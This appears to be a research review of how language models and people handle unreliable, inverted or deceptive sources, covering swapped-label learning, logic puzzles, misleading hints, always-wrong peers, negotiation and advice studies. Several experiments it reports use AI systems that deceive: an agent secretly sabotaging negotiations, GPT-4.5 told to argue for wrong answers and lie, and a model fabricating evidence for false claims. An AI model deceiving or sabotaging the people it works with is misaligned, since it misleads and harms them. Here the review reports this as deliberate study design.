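A measurement in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) helps explain why so many small models end up near chance. Gao and Gao tested four sizes of the Qwen3 base model on prompts containing 12 examples of sentences sorted into categories such as animals and food. They ran each prompt twice, once with the ordinary labels and once with the two labels swapped. For each prompt, they calculated the margin, the logarithm of the odds the model gives the label that fits the examples. A margin of zero means even odds.

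With ordinary labels, the examples and the meaning of the words favor the same answer, so their effects add up. With swapped labels, the effect of meaning is subtracted:

margin with ordinary labels = examples + meaning

margin with swapped labels = examples − meaning

Gao and Gao could solve these two equations for each model:

| Parameters | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | Examples | Meaning |
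|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The examples and the meaning of the words combine like the log-odds of two forecasters who disagree. The smallest model does use the examples, but the meaning of the words almost exactly cancels them out. As models get larger, the effect of the examples grows faster than that of the meaning. At 8 billion parameters, the margin of 1.05 gives odds of almost 3 to 1 in favor of the swapped label. With ordinary labels, the same model's odds are over 800 to 1.

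Instruction tuning made both effects about two and a half times as strong in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 7.30 for the examples and 6.75 for the meaning. The two effects still nearly cancel, so the tuned model only half follows swapped labels.

Gao and Gao also traced how the models use the examples, by transferring parts of the internal state from one prompt to another and observing how the answer changed. Attention heads in the middle layers store the category of each example sentence with the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in later layers find the labels stored with the same category and copy them. The model can therefore answer "negative" for a good review because that label followed the other good reviews, without working out the opposite of "positive". A separate group of heads reduces the influence of word meaning, and their combined effect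 is more than twice as large in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the smallest model.

A model that copies labels from its examples can give the wrong answer if the examples don't include both labels. Liu gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, four models gave "dog" a probability of less than 0.2%. So even small models can disregard a label's meaning, but this is not the same as learning a reversed rule. In one of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers almost always favored the correct answer before later layers replaced it.

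Larger and newer models can also overcome what they learned in training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B on counterfactual images, which conflict with patterns learned in training. After 16 examples, both models assigned a much higher probability to the correct color or count, while their answers for ordinary images barely changed. But the correct answer was what the image showed, so the models had to override their training without having to reverse the evidence in front of them.

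### Liars in logic puzzles

A prompt can also say outright that a source lies. Knights-and-knaves puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives this example:

- Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight.
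- Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

If Zoey is a knight, she is telling the truth, so Oliver is a knave and his statement is false. But both halves of his "if and only if" statement would then be false, which makes the statement true. This is a contradiction, so Zoey must be a knave. Her statement is therefore false, and Oliver is a knight.

The last step inverts a liar's statement by treating it as evidence for the opposite. The solver also has to detect the liar, but does so by finding a contradiction instead of checking a record of past statements.

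Even a small model can carry out this inversion when it reasons in writing. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) prints a correct solution to a knights-and-knaves puzzle from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in logic. In the puzzle, Owen says that Penelope is a knight if and only if she is a knave, and the model concludes that Owen is a knave and that his statement is false. A single solution doesn't show how reliably the model does this.

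Scores on these puzzles are a poor measure of inversion, because a model may correctly treat a knave's statement as false but fail on the rest of the logic, which can be much harder. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes the task as challenging even with two people, since their statements can combine "and", "or", "not" and "if" in several layers. An answer counts only if it identifies both people correctly. The puzzles in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) have up to eight people, which allows up to 256 combinations of knights and knaves.

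### Hints that the prompt calls false

The small reasoning models that Guo and colleagues tested could act on a reversed conclusion when given it, but failed to draw it themselves. When a professor rejected an option, the option's odds fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma, averaged on a log scale. But when a predictor with a stated accuracy of 0% chose an option, the option's odds rose about sevenfold in Qwen and sixfold in Gemma.

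The models responded to the stated accuracy, but far too weakly. Raising it from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the predictor's choice by about 360, but it multiplied them by only 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Explicit warnings also had a limited effect. When Guo and colleagues placed hints in what looked like a retrieved web page and added a warning not to trust them, both models still moved toward the hinted answer, though less than without the warning.

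This habit could come from training. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions with hints from two sources, only one of which was informative. They then rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, regardless of the hint's source. Afterwards, it followed the uninformative source as well. A language model rewarded for agreeing with people might learn to follow hints in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that Qwen and Gemma did.

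Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, tested larger reasoning models with a hint that was always correct. They used 158 questions that resemble familiar problems but have different solutions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 23% of them correctly on its own and 93% when the prompt included the correct answer. When the prompt also included the false statement "The reference answers are incorrect", its accuracy fell to 51%.

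R1 would have scored about 23% again if it had ignored the hint, and close to zero if it had believed the warning and ruled out the hinted answer. Wu and colleagues take its higher score as a sign that models depend strongly on answers they have seen. But checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one, so R1 may have recognized that the answer was right and the warning wrong. For some of the other models, the warning lowered accuracy to or below the level without a hint. Scores below that level could mean that the models sometimes ruled out the hinted answer, although Wu and colleagues suggest that the contradictory prompt may simply have confused them.

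### How similar is this to inverting an expert?

In Anand and colleagues' forecasting task, a coin toss decides each outcome, so the model has no opinion of its own to overcome. The experts give no reasons that it could check, either. The other tasks differ from this in several ways:

| Task | How the model learns of the reversal | What makes inversion difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Every example shows it | The labels have the opposite meaning |
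| Knights and knaves | The prompt says that knaves lie | The model has to deduce who the knaves are |
| Hint from a source with 0% accuracy | The prompt gives the accuracy | The model tends to follow hints |
| Misleading expert | Past outcomes reveal it | The model has to find the expert among several |

The closest comparison is with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which have no prior meaning that conflicts with the rule in the examples. All four Qwen3 models favored the correct label, with margins from 0.32 for the smallest model to 2.43 for the largest. If the misleading expert were the only one on the panel, a model could use the same copying method to reverse the expert's advice without any concept of opposites. It would look up earlier rounds in which the expert said "sunny", find that the weather was nearly always rainy, and answer "rainy".

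Copying outcomes from earlier rounds is harder with four experts. If the model looks for rounds where all four forecasts were similar to the current ones, two experts who are right about half the time will influence the search as much as the misleading one. To copy the right outcomes, the model has to search by the misleading expert's forecast alone, so it has to identify which expert matters. Flipped-label tests don't measure this, because each example contains only one text to classify.

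If a note with a running count replaces the earlier rounds, the model has nothing to copy. It has to infer from an entry like "B:3/51" that the opposite of B's forecast is likely, just as it would have to from a stated accuracy. Anand and colleagues never gave DeepSeek-V3 a note with the rule "predict the opposite of B", so their results don't show whether it would have followed that rule.

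## How do language models treat unreliable peers and sources in realistic tasks?

Language models can often work out which of several sources is reliable, but they don't always act on this knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, shared projects and negotiations, where it is usually best to ignore a bad source or plan around it. This evidence is therefore more about detecting and discounting bad advice than about inverting it.

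Tasks also differ in what information they give the model about its sources. A model that sees past predictions alongside the true outcomes can count each source's errors, as in the forecasting task. If it sees only the past answers, it has to judge them using its own knowledge. If it has no past answers, it can only guess a source's reliability from a label such as "government agency" or "social media user".

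### One peer who is always right and one who is always wrong

In the first experiments in *Epistemic Context Learning*, a model answers a question after seeing the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The prompt also shows both peers' answers to five earlier questions, but doesn't mark which are correct. The model therefore has no outcome feedback, though solving even one of the earlier questions itself would give it a good idea of which peer to follow.

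The researchers trained small models by rewarding correct final answers, then changed the peers' behavior in two tests. In the first test, the peers swap roles on the new question, so the one with the perfect record is wrong and the other is right. A model that relies on the record should now do badly. In the second test, both peers are wrong, and the model can be right only by finding the answer itself. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B on Math500, a set of math problems, along with those of two simple strategies:

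| Learner | Usual peers | Roles swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the peer with the better record | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen trained and tested without peers | 64.9% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, sees the peers' answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, also sees their current reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |

The 5.4% implies that the model given only answers nearly always picked one of the two on offer. It must therefore have sided with the peer with the better record on about 73% of questions in the usual version and 38% in the swapped version. On average, it sided with that peer 55% of the time and picked the correct answer 68% of the time. The model was mostly judging which of the current answers looked right, and the record had little influence. Even that influence is uncertain, because every Math500 score is a multiple of 1/37, which suggests that there were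 37 test questions. The drop from 73.0% to 62.2% would then be only four questions.

The researchers call the collapse to 5.4% a sign of blind conformity. But one peer had always been right during training, so choosing between the two answers had worked, and even a model that made perfect use of the record would have failed this test.

### Judging the peers before seeing the question

To make models use the history, the researchers split the task into two stages. In the first stage, the model sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer is. In the second, it sees this summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. During training, the model can earn a separate reward for the first stage, which is 1 if it names the reliable peer and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows how Qwen 2.5-3B did with different kinds of training when it saw only the peers'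 answers. LiveCode is a set of coding problems.

| Stages | Reward | Math500 | LiveCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Correct answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| One | Correct answer and naming the peer | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| Two | Correct answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two | Correct answer and naming the peer | 81.1% | 89.2% |

The extra reward helped only when the stages were separate. With a single stage, the model could earn that reward by naming whichever peer's current answer seemed right, without studying the record. With two stages, both rewards, and access to the peers' current reasoning, it answered every test question correctly.

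The researchers also tried a harder version with four peers, one always right and three always wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they recorded whether each model named the right peer in the first stage and whether it then answered correctly. Only the two Qwen models had been trained for the task. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the 40 test questions:

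| Model | Named the reliable peer | Correct answers after naming that peer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 of 40 | 37 of 37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36 of 40 | 31 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34 of 40 | 29 of 34 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 21 of 40 | 14 of 21 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 16 of 40 | 12 of 16 |

The reliable peer was always right, so a model that named this peer and then copied its answer would have scored 100% in the last column. Only Gemini scored 100%. The others sometimes identified the reliable peer and still gave a different answer. Some doubt was reasonable, because the required summary only names the most trustworthy peer in one sentence. It leaves out that this peer had been right five times out of five and that the others had always been wrong.

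The Qwen models' low counts reflect the lack of an answer key. Qwen 3-8B named the reliable peer 86.7% of the time on the easier questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but only 40% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. This is probably because it couldn't tell which of the past GPQA answers were correct, whereas with outcome feedback it would only have had to count each peer's correct answers.

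The two-stage method makes some models rely heavily on the record. When the researchers swapped the peers' reliability on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, so it seems to have checked the trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge.

None of these experiments gives a model a reason to invert a peer's wrong answer, since a wrong answer to these questions has no single opposite. A model that has found a peer who is always right also gains nothing from the others. The reward for naming the reliable peer therefore teaches a model to select a peer, and the model could earn it every time without detecting that another peer was always wrong.

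### How much to rely on a partner

Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios of shared work, from conflicting advice to joint schedules. Each has three decisions, such as whether to check a partner's result, help the partner or take over. The prompt states how the partner behaves, how likely each outcome is and what everything costs. The researchers could therefore calculate the best action at every point by working backward from the last decision:

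expected cost of an action = expected cost now + average cost of the best decisions afterwards

The average covers all the feedback that the action might produce, so it includes the value of learning about the partner.

Across seven models, the share of decisions that matched the best action ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B had the lowest rate, at 56.5%.

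Many of the errors came from models that responded to the evidence, but badly. In one scenario, the best policy is to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeds and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to increase protection after a failure, but they paid for too much of it in both cases.

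Models also paid for tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test a partner, Sonnet bought a test 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In 17 of those scenarios, no test could have improved a later decision, but Sonnet still bought one in 15. The equivalent in the weather town would be paying for one more check on D after 95 errors. The check would make the estimate of D's accuracy slightly more precise, but the learner would invert D's forecasts with or without it.

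Some of the same models passed up useful information that they could have gained through ordinary work. In one scenario, a team can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two. Reserving both has a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 against 1.860), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Chu and Huang found 15 scenarios with such a trade-off. Sol made the better first choice in all of them, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. In the forecasting task, the model is given every expert's record, but a model that works with real partners may never discover that one of them is misleading if it sees only their joint results.

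To test whether wrong beliefs about partners caused the errors, Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities in 24 of the scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Each model had a net gain of one correct decision, out of 59 for Luna and 46 for Haiku. In the simpler one-step choices that Sun and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 acted reliably on correct probabilities when it could reason first. Decisions that affect later information and costs are harder, so knowing how reliable a partner is isn't enough to choose correctly.

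### Recognizing a saboteur

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the honest agents could pass it without the saboteur. Every project had at least seven possible deals that all four honest agents could accept, but one or two of these agents held out for better terms.

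After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted each of the others, and they carried only these scores into the next negotiation. In one version, an agent counted each of the others' positive and negative actions, and a formula turned the counts into a score. The formula gives older evidence less weight, but is otherwise the same as the estimate that starts from Beta(1,1). Nobody told the agents who the saboteur was, so the counts depended on their own judgment of what had happened.

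The researchers concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth negotiation with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5–100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. Yet the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements in any condition. The researchers then added guidance on how to use the scores when proposing deals and voting. These are Grok's results with one hard bargainer, with ranges covering the three scoring methods:

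| What the honest agents received | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores without guidance | 35.5–45.0% |
| The same scores with guidance | 61.5–66.0% |
| Random scores with guidance | 55.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with guidance | 49.0% |

The second and third rows use the same scores, so the improvement of 16.5 to 30.5 points came entirely from the guidance. Grok had evidently detected the saboteur but did not use that knowledge until it was told how. Guidance also seems to work better with accurate scores, since neither random nor identical scores led to significantly more agreements than no scores.

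Gemini benefited less, even though it was better than Grok at identifying the saboteur when both chose their own criteria for trust. With two hard bargainers, neither scores nor guidance significantly changed its agreement rate. When Gemini had trust scores, around 90% of its failed negotiations included a near miss, in which one honest agent joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that would have suited all the honest agents. That honest agent had usually identified the saboteur, but in its private reasoning it mentioned in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

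If a saboteur rejects every deal, its vote is easy to predict but contains no information about the deal. An agent that inverted the vote, accepting whatever the saboteur rejected, would accept bad deals too. The other agents can instead plan for the rejection and try to win the remaining four votes. Sarker and colleagues found that models did this more often with guidance. Among the proposals the researchers examined, the share designed to pass without the saboteur rose from 0–13% without trust scores to 41–52% with scores and guidance.

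In the forecasting task, DeepSeek-V3's notes recorded who was unreliable but included no rule for using that information, so they resemble trust scores without guidance. Grok's improvement suggests that adding a rule such as "predict the opposite of B" could help, though Gemini's results suggest the benefit would depend on the model.

### Betting on a human or an algorithm

Labelling a source as a human expert or an algorithm can influence whether a model chooses it, even when the model sees the true outcomes. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right. The six tasks included diagnosing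 heart disease and predicting students' performance.

The researchers ran the experiment in mid-2024 with eight models and in January 2026 with six newer ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. They compared a smaller and a larger model from each family. Their statistical models imply roughly these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
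|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 97% | over 99% |

In 2024, the smaller models usually bet on the algorithm even when it did no better than a coin toss and the human was right 90% of the time. They could have avoided this by counting the errors in ten rounds. When the researchers called the predictors "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B" instead, the models showed no overall preference, so the bias probably came from the words "human" and "algorithm".

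The same models gave human experts higher ratings when asked directly how much they would trust each, without seeing any predictions. The average difference was between 5 and 31 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. This stated preference was the opposite of the bias in their bets.

By 2026, the bias in the bets was much smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The newer models were good at identifying the better of two sources from a short record that included outcomes. This task is the closest of these to the forecasting experiment, but it still tests selection between sources. The worse predictor guessed at random, so inverting its guesses would not have helped, and a model could only bet on a predictor, never against one.

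### Sources without a track record

Even without information about a source's past accuracy, a model can start with a reasonable guess about its reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models equally plausible but contradictory claims from different sources about fictional people, places and organizations, such as two dates of birth. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

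Such preferences are like a Bayesian learner's prior, which should give way to a source's record once outcomes are available. Schuster and colleagues gave the models no outcomes, so they did not test whether this happens. They found that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse a model's preference, even though repetition adds no evidence.

Labels that describe the purpose of a text can have an even larger effect. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, added a wrong answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions and presented the same answer under different labels. GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly when no wrong answer was added. It gave that wrong answer 95.6% of the time when the label was "Instruction", 80.2% for "Reference", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% for "Example". Added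 wrong answers had almost no effect on arithmetic problems, where a model has to calculate the result.

A label's apparent authority can't fully explain its effect, because Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer 88.4% of the time under the invented label "Zorple", slightly more often than under "Instruction". Models may instead treat text labelled "Example" as not meant to answer the current question. In either case, the label changes how much the model uses the text but gives no evidence of the text's accuracy.

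Models may also rely on a source even when they can identify it as less trustworthy. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models on questions about fictional subjects, such as the budget of an invented government agency. The only relevant document was untrustworthy, such as a piece of fan fiction. The instructions were to disregard untrustworthy sources and abstain if unsure. Every model still gave the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. When asked separately, all of them could say which sources were more trustworthy. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and models that reasoned before answering did best.

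Models can also look for signs of deliberate deception. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent evidence for false claims and revise it until it seemed credible. Other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. For the most subtle claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with it. Across all models and claims, the fabricated evidence raised belief by 93% on average. The effect was smaller when another model analyzed the likely intent behind the evidence and warned the model being tested.

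The warning is a way of discounting a deceiver's arguments, but in principle those arguments could count against a claim. A listener who knows that someone argues only for false claims should believe a claim less after hearing that person defend it. Wan and colleagues' results show a faint sign of this shift for less convincing evidence, which they produced with an older method. For the most subtle claims, this evidence lowered GPT-5's average rating from 1.94 to 1.72 and Llama3-8B's from 2.00 to 1.79. These models may have taken a poor argument as a sign that no better one existed, or noticed specific errors in it. The same evidence slightly raised the ratings of all three Qwen models.

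## Do people learn to use an adviser who is always wrong?

Adults usually come to rely less on an adviser who is always wrong, as long as they find out the right answers. There is little evidence that they learn to do the opposite of what the adviser says. Three- and four-year-olds have learned to do the opposite, but in a simple game with two boxes and an unfamiliar signal.

### An adviser that argues for the wrong answer

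The closest test with adults is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first three of its four experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is accelerating forward (it moves forward). The questions were so hard that students in the first two experiments got only 49% right, no better than guessing.

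Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model, GPT-4.5, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. These are the shares of students who adopted the model's answer to the fifth question:

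| Experiment | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 40% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% | 3% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% | 3% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% | 3% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% | 3% |

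Students who got outcome feedback saw the right answer after each conversation. A hint was a single message that named an answer without giving reasons. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In Experiment 3, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, with an average of 95%.

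With feedback, the students learned something about the adviser's reliability. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, while the always-right adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95%. But on the fifth question, which was about something the students knew less about, 61% adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer.

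### What inversion would look like

Suppose a student leans slightly toward "forward" and the adviser, who has been wrong four times out of four, argues for "backward". A student who inverts this advice becomes more confident in "forward" and almost never switches. Students who invert the advice should therefore adopt the adviser's answer less often than students who ignore the adviser.

Jones and colleagues estimated that rate with a formula:

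chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

Suppose that, without advice, a student with no confidence in an answer would switch half the time and a completely certain one never would. In Experiment 1, this assumption gives an average switching rate of 40%. Students switched significantly more often, 61% of the time, when the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, so on average it still pulled them toward its answers. The researchers didn't measure how often students change their minds without advice. If such students usually keep their first answer, the true baseline is below 40% and the adviser's pull was stronger than this comparison suggests.

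A few students could have inverted the adviser's advice without it being visible in the average. About 36 students in this group took part in the fifth conversation, and about 14 of them kept their original answer. Some of those 14 may have taken the adviser's disagreement as a sign that they were right, but others may have ignored the adviser or found its argument weak.

Experiment 3 can't show inversion on the fifth question because the baseline switch rate was too low. With a baseline of about 3% and around 50 students per group, one or two students would have switched if they had all ignored the hints, so a result of zero could easily have happened by chance. The switch rates were 6% for hints and 21% for conversations, neither significantly above the baseline, which shows that students had discounted the adviser heavily.

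As in the weather example, a better test of inversion is whether students switch answers when the adviser agrees with them, since only a student who inverts the advice has a reason to switch. The adviser agreed with each student in two of their first four conversations. An always-wrong adviser agreed only when the student's original answer was wrong, so every switch would have corrected an error.

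Jones and colleagues give adoption rates only for conversations in which the adviser disagreed, but their overall accuracy figure for the first four questions in Experiment 1 can be used to estimate what happened in the rest. The following table is based on the assumptions that nobody changed an answer the adviser agreed with and that the half-right adviser was equally persuasive whether right or wrong. For conversations in which the adviser disagreed, it uses the midpoint between each group's adoption rates in the first and fourth conversations.

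| Adviser | Students | Right when it disagreed | Right when it agreed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 42 | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Half right | 44 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 37 | 55% | 0% | 27% |

Across all three groups, this predicts an accuracy of 58%, the same as the observed accuracy. If the students with the always-wrong adviser had started switching away from shared answers in the third conversation, accuracy would have been about 66%. The estimate is too rough to rule out a few switches, but widespread inversion would have shown up. A similar calculation for Experiment 3 predicts about 54%, which also matches the observed accuracy.

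Only Experiment 3 gives a direct figure for conversations in which the adviser agreed with the student. On average, students' confidence moved 8 points away from the shared answer. This doesn't establish that students inverted the advice, because the figure combines right and wrong advisers, with and without feedback. Students also began with an average confidence of 87%, which left much more room for it to fall than to rise. Occasionally, the model also abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend and corrected a student who agreed with it.

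Four errors are not many, so some caution about inverting the adviser's answers is reasonable. A Bayesian learner starting from a Beta(1,1) prior would already treat the adviser's fifth answer as 5 to 1 evidence for the opposite, but one that expects reversed advisers to be rare would need more errors before inverting. The students also had a reason not to judge by the record alone, because they could check the adviser's arguments. Neither point explains why the false arguments were so effective. On the fifth question in Experiment 1, averaged over the three groups, the advisers were at least as persuasive when their answer was false (82%) as when it was true (76%).

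### Learning how far to trust a cue

Hints are closer than conversations to the forecasts of A, B, C and D because they contain no arguments. When students received feedback, the share who switched from their own answer to an always-wrong adviser's hint fell from 29% on the first question to 4% on the fourth. The adviser's record did not affect adoption significantly more in conversations than with hints. Jones and colleagues see this as consistent with students learning "cue validity", or how well the adviser's answer predicts the truth. On this interpretation, conversation makes any answer more persuasive, whatever the adviser's record.

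With an always-wrong adviser, the students seem to have stopped at treating the cue as worthless.

Experiment 4 complicates this explanation. It used adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants assigned an answer to defend. All the decision-makers received feedback, and none had an always-wrong adviser. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, whose records were equally informative, the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers got less credit for being right because they often couldn't explain the right answer convincingly.

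### Learning without the right answers

Without feedback, the adviser's record did not significantly affect whether students followed the advice on the fifth question. In Experiment 2, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% of students and the always-right one persuaded 90%.

The students didn't believe everything they were told. On the first four questions, about which they were fairly sure, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the always-right adviser. The gap appeared in the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, so the students were probably noticing that some arguments were poor. But they judged each argument separately and didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but no more often than the half-right one.

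Earlier studies found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. According to Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the dates of historical events and then showed them an adviser's estimates. Someone who knows roughly when the US Constitution was signed can tell that 1450 is a bad guess. A wrong answer to a two-option question doesn't stand out in this way.

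Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people also came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This helps people judge advisers if their own answers are usually right. Suppose a listener is right on 80% of two-option questions. An always-right adviser will agree with the listener on 80% of the questions and an always-wrong one on only 20%, so agreement is a useful substitute for feedback. If the listener is right only 50% of the time, both advisers will agree on half the questions, and agreement won't help the listener tell them apart. Jones and colleagues set up their questions this way, with each adviser agreeing with the student twice and disagreeing twice, and the student having been right on two of the four questions.

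### Mistake or deception?

Students who received feedback knew that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable. At the end of Experiment 1, they rated how often it was incorrect at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right adviser. They rated their likelihood of following its recommendations in a real situation at only 2.5 on average, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. Like DeepSeek-V3 in the forecasting task, they detected the problem but did not fully act on it.

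They were less sure why the adviser was wrong. They rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer at 5.9. Only the second explanation was true, because the researchers had told GPT-4.5 which answer to defend and allowed it to lie.

The reason for an adviser's errors affects what to expect next. Someone who has made four honest mistakes about physics may still know the answer to a question about probability. An adviser told to defend wrong answers will probably be wrong again, whatever the subject, which makes the case for inverting its advice stronger. A student who couldn't tell the two apart had less reason to expect the errors to continue.

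People find this kind of reasoning difficult even with only one report. *Deception in evidential reasoning* found that people made substantial errors when allowing for the possibility that a single source was lying, such as neglecting how common each possibility was to begin with. They reasoned better when independent sources confirmed or contradicted the report. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had no second adviser for comparison.

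### Truthful clues from a misleading source

An adviser can mislead without saying anything false. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, studied this with a game in which players guessed the position and size of a rectangle on a 10-by-10 grid. A provider who knew the answer chose four points to reveal as clues, each correctly marked as inside or outside the rectangle.

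A helpful provider might mark two opposite corners of the rectangle. A misleading one might mark points close together near the middle, so that a trusting player draws a rectangle that is much too small. A player who realizes the provider is misleading them should draw a large rectangle.

Alister and colleagues compared the players with a Bayesian model, in which the learner and the provider reason about each other:

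P(rectangle given clue) ∝ P(clue given rectangle) × P(rectangle)

P(clue given rectangle) ∝ P(learner believes rectangle given clue)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α describes the provider's intentions. If one clue would give the learner a 40% belief in the true rectangle and another only 10%, a provider with α = 1 is four times as likely to give the first clue as the second. With α = −1, it is four times as likely to give the second, and with α = 0 it chooses at random. As with a log-odds weight, the learner should trust the source if α is positive, ignore its intentions if α is zero, and correct for an attempt to mislead if α is negative.

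Each of two experiments had about 800 players, each paired with one of four providers. A helpful provider wanted the player to do well, and a random one showed points picked by a computer. The other two wanted the player to do badly. The "uninformative" provider knew that the player was suspicious, while the "misleading" provider believed that the player was unaware of its intentions. Half the players read a story explaining this, and the others had to work it out from the clues. In Experiment 2, players also saw the true rectangle after every other round.

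At the end, the players said what kind of provider they thought they had. The percentages below show how many were right. For the last two providers, the researchers accepted either "uninformative" or "misleading" as correct.

| Provider | Story, no feedback | Story, feedback | No story, no feedback | No story, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 82% | 94% | 46% | 76% |
| Random | 64% | 51% | 30% | 30% |
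| Uninformative | 89% | 82% | 47% | 47% |
| Misleading | 83% | 81% | 5% | 3% |

With the story, most players correctly said that the misleading provider was unhelpful, but they had learned this from the story. Without it, almost nobody recognized this provider, although guessing among the four descriptions would have been right half the time. Even seeing true rectangles didn't help players recognize it. Those who failed evidently thought its clues were either helpful or random.

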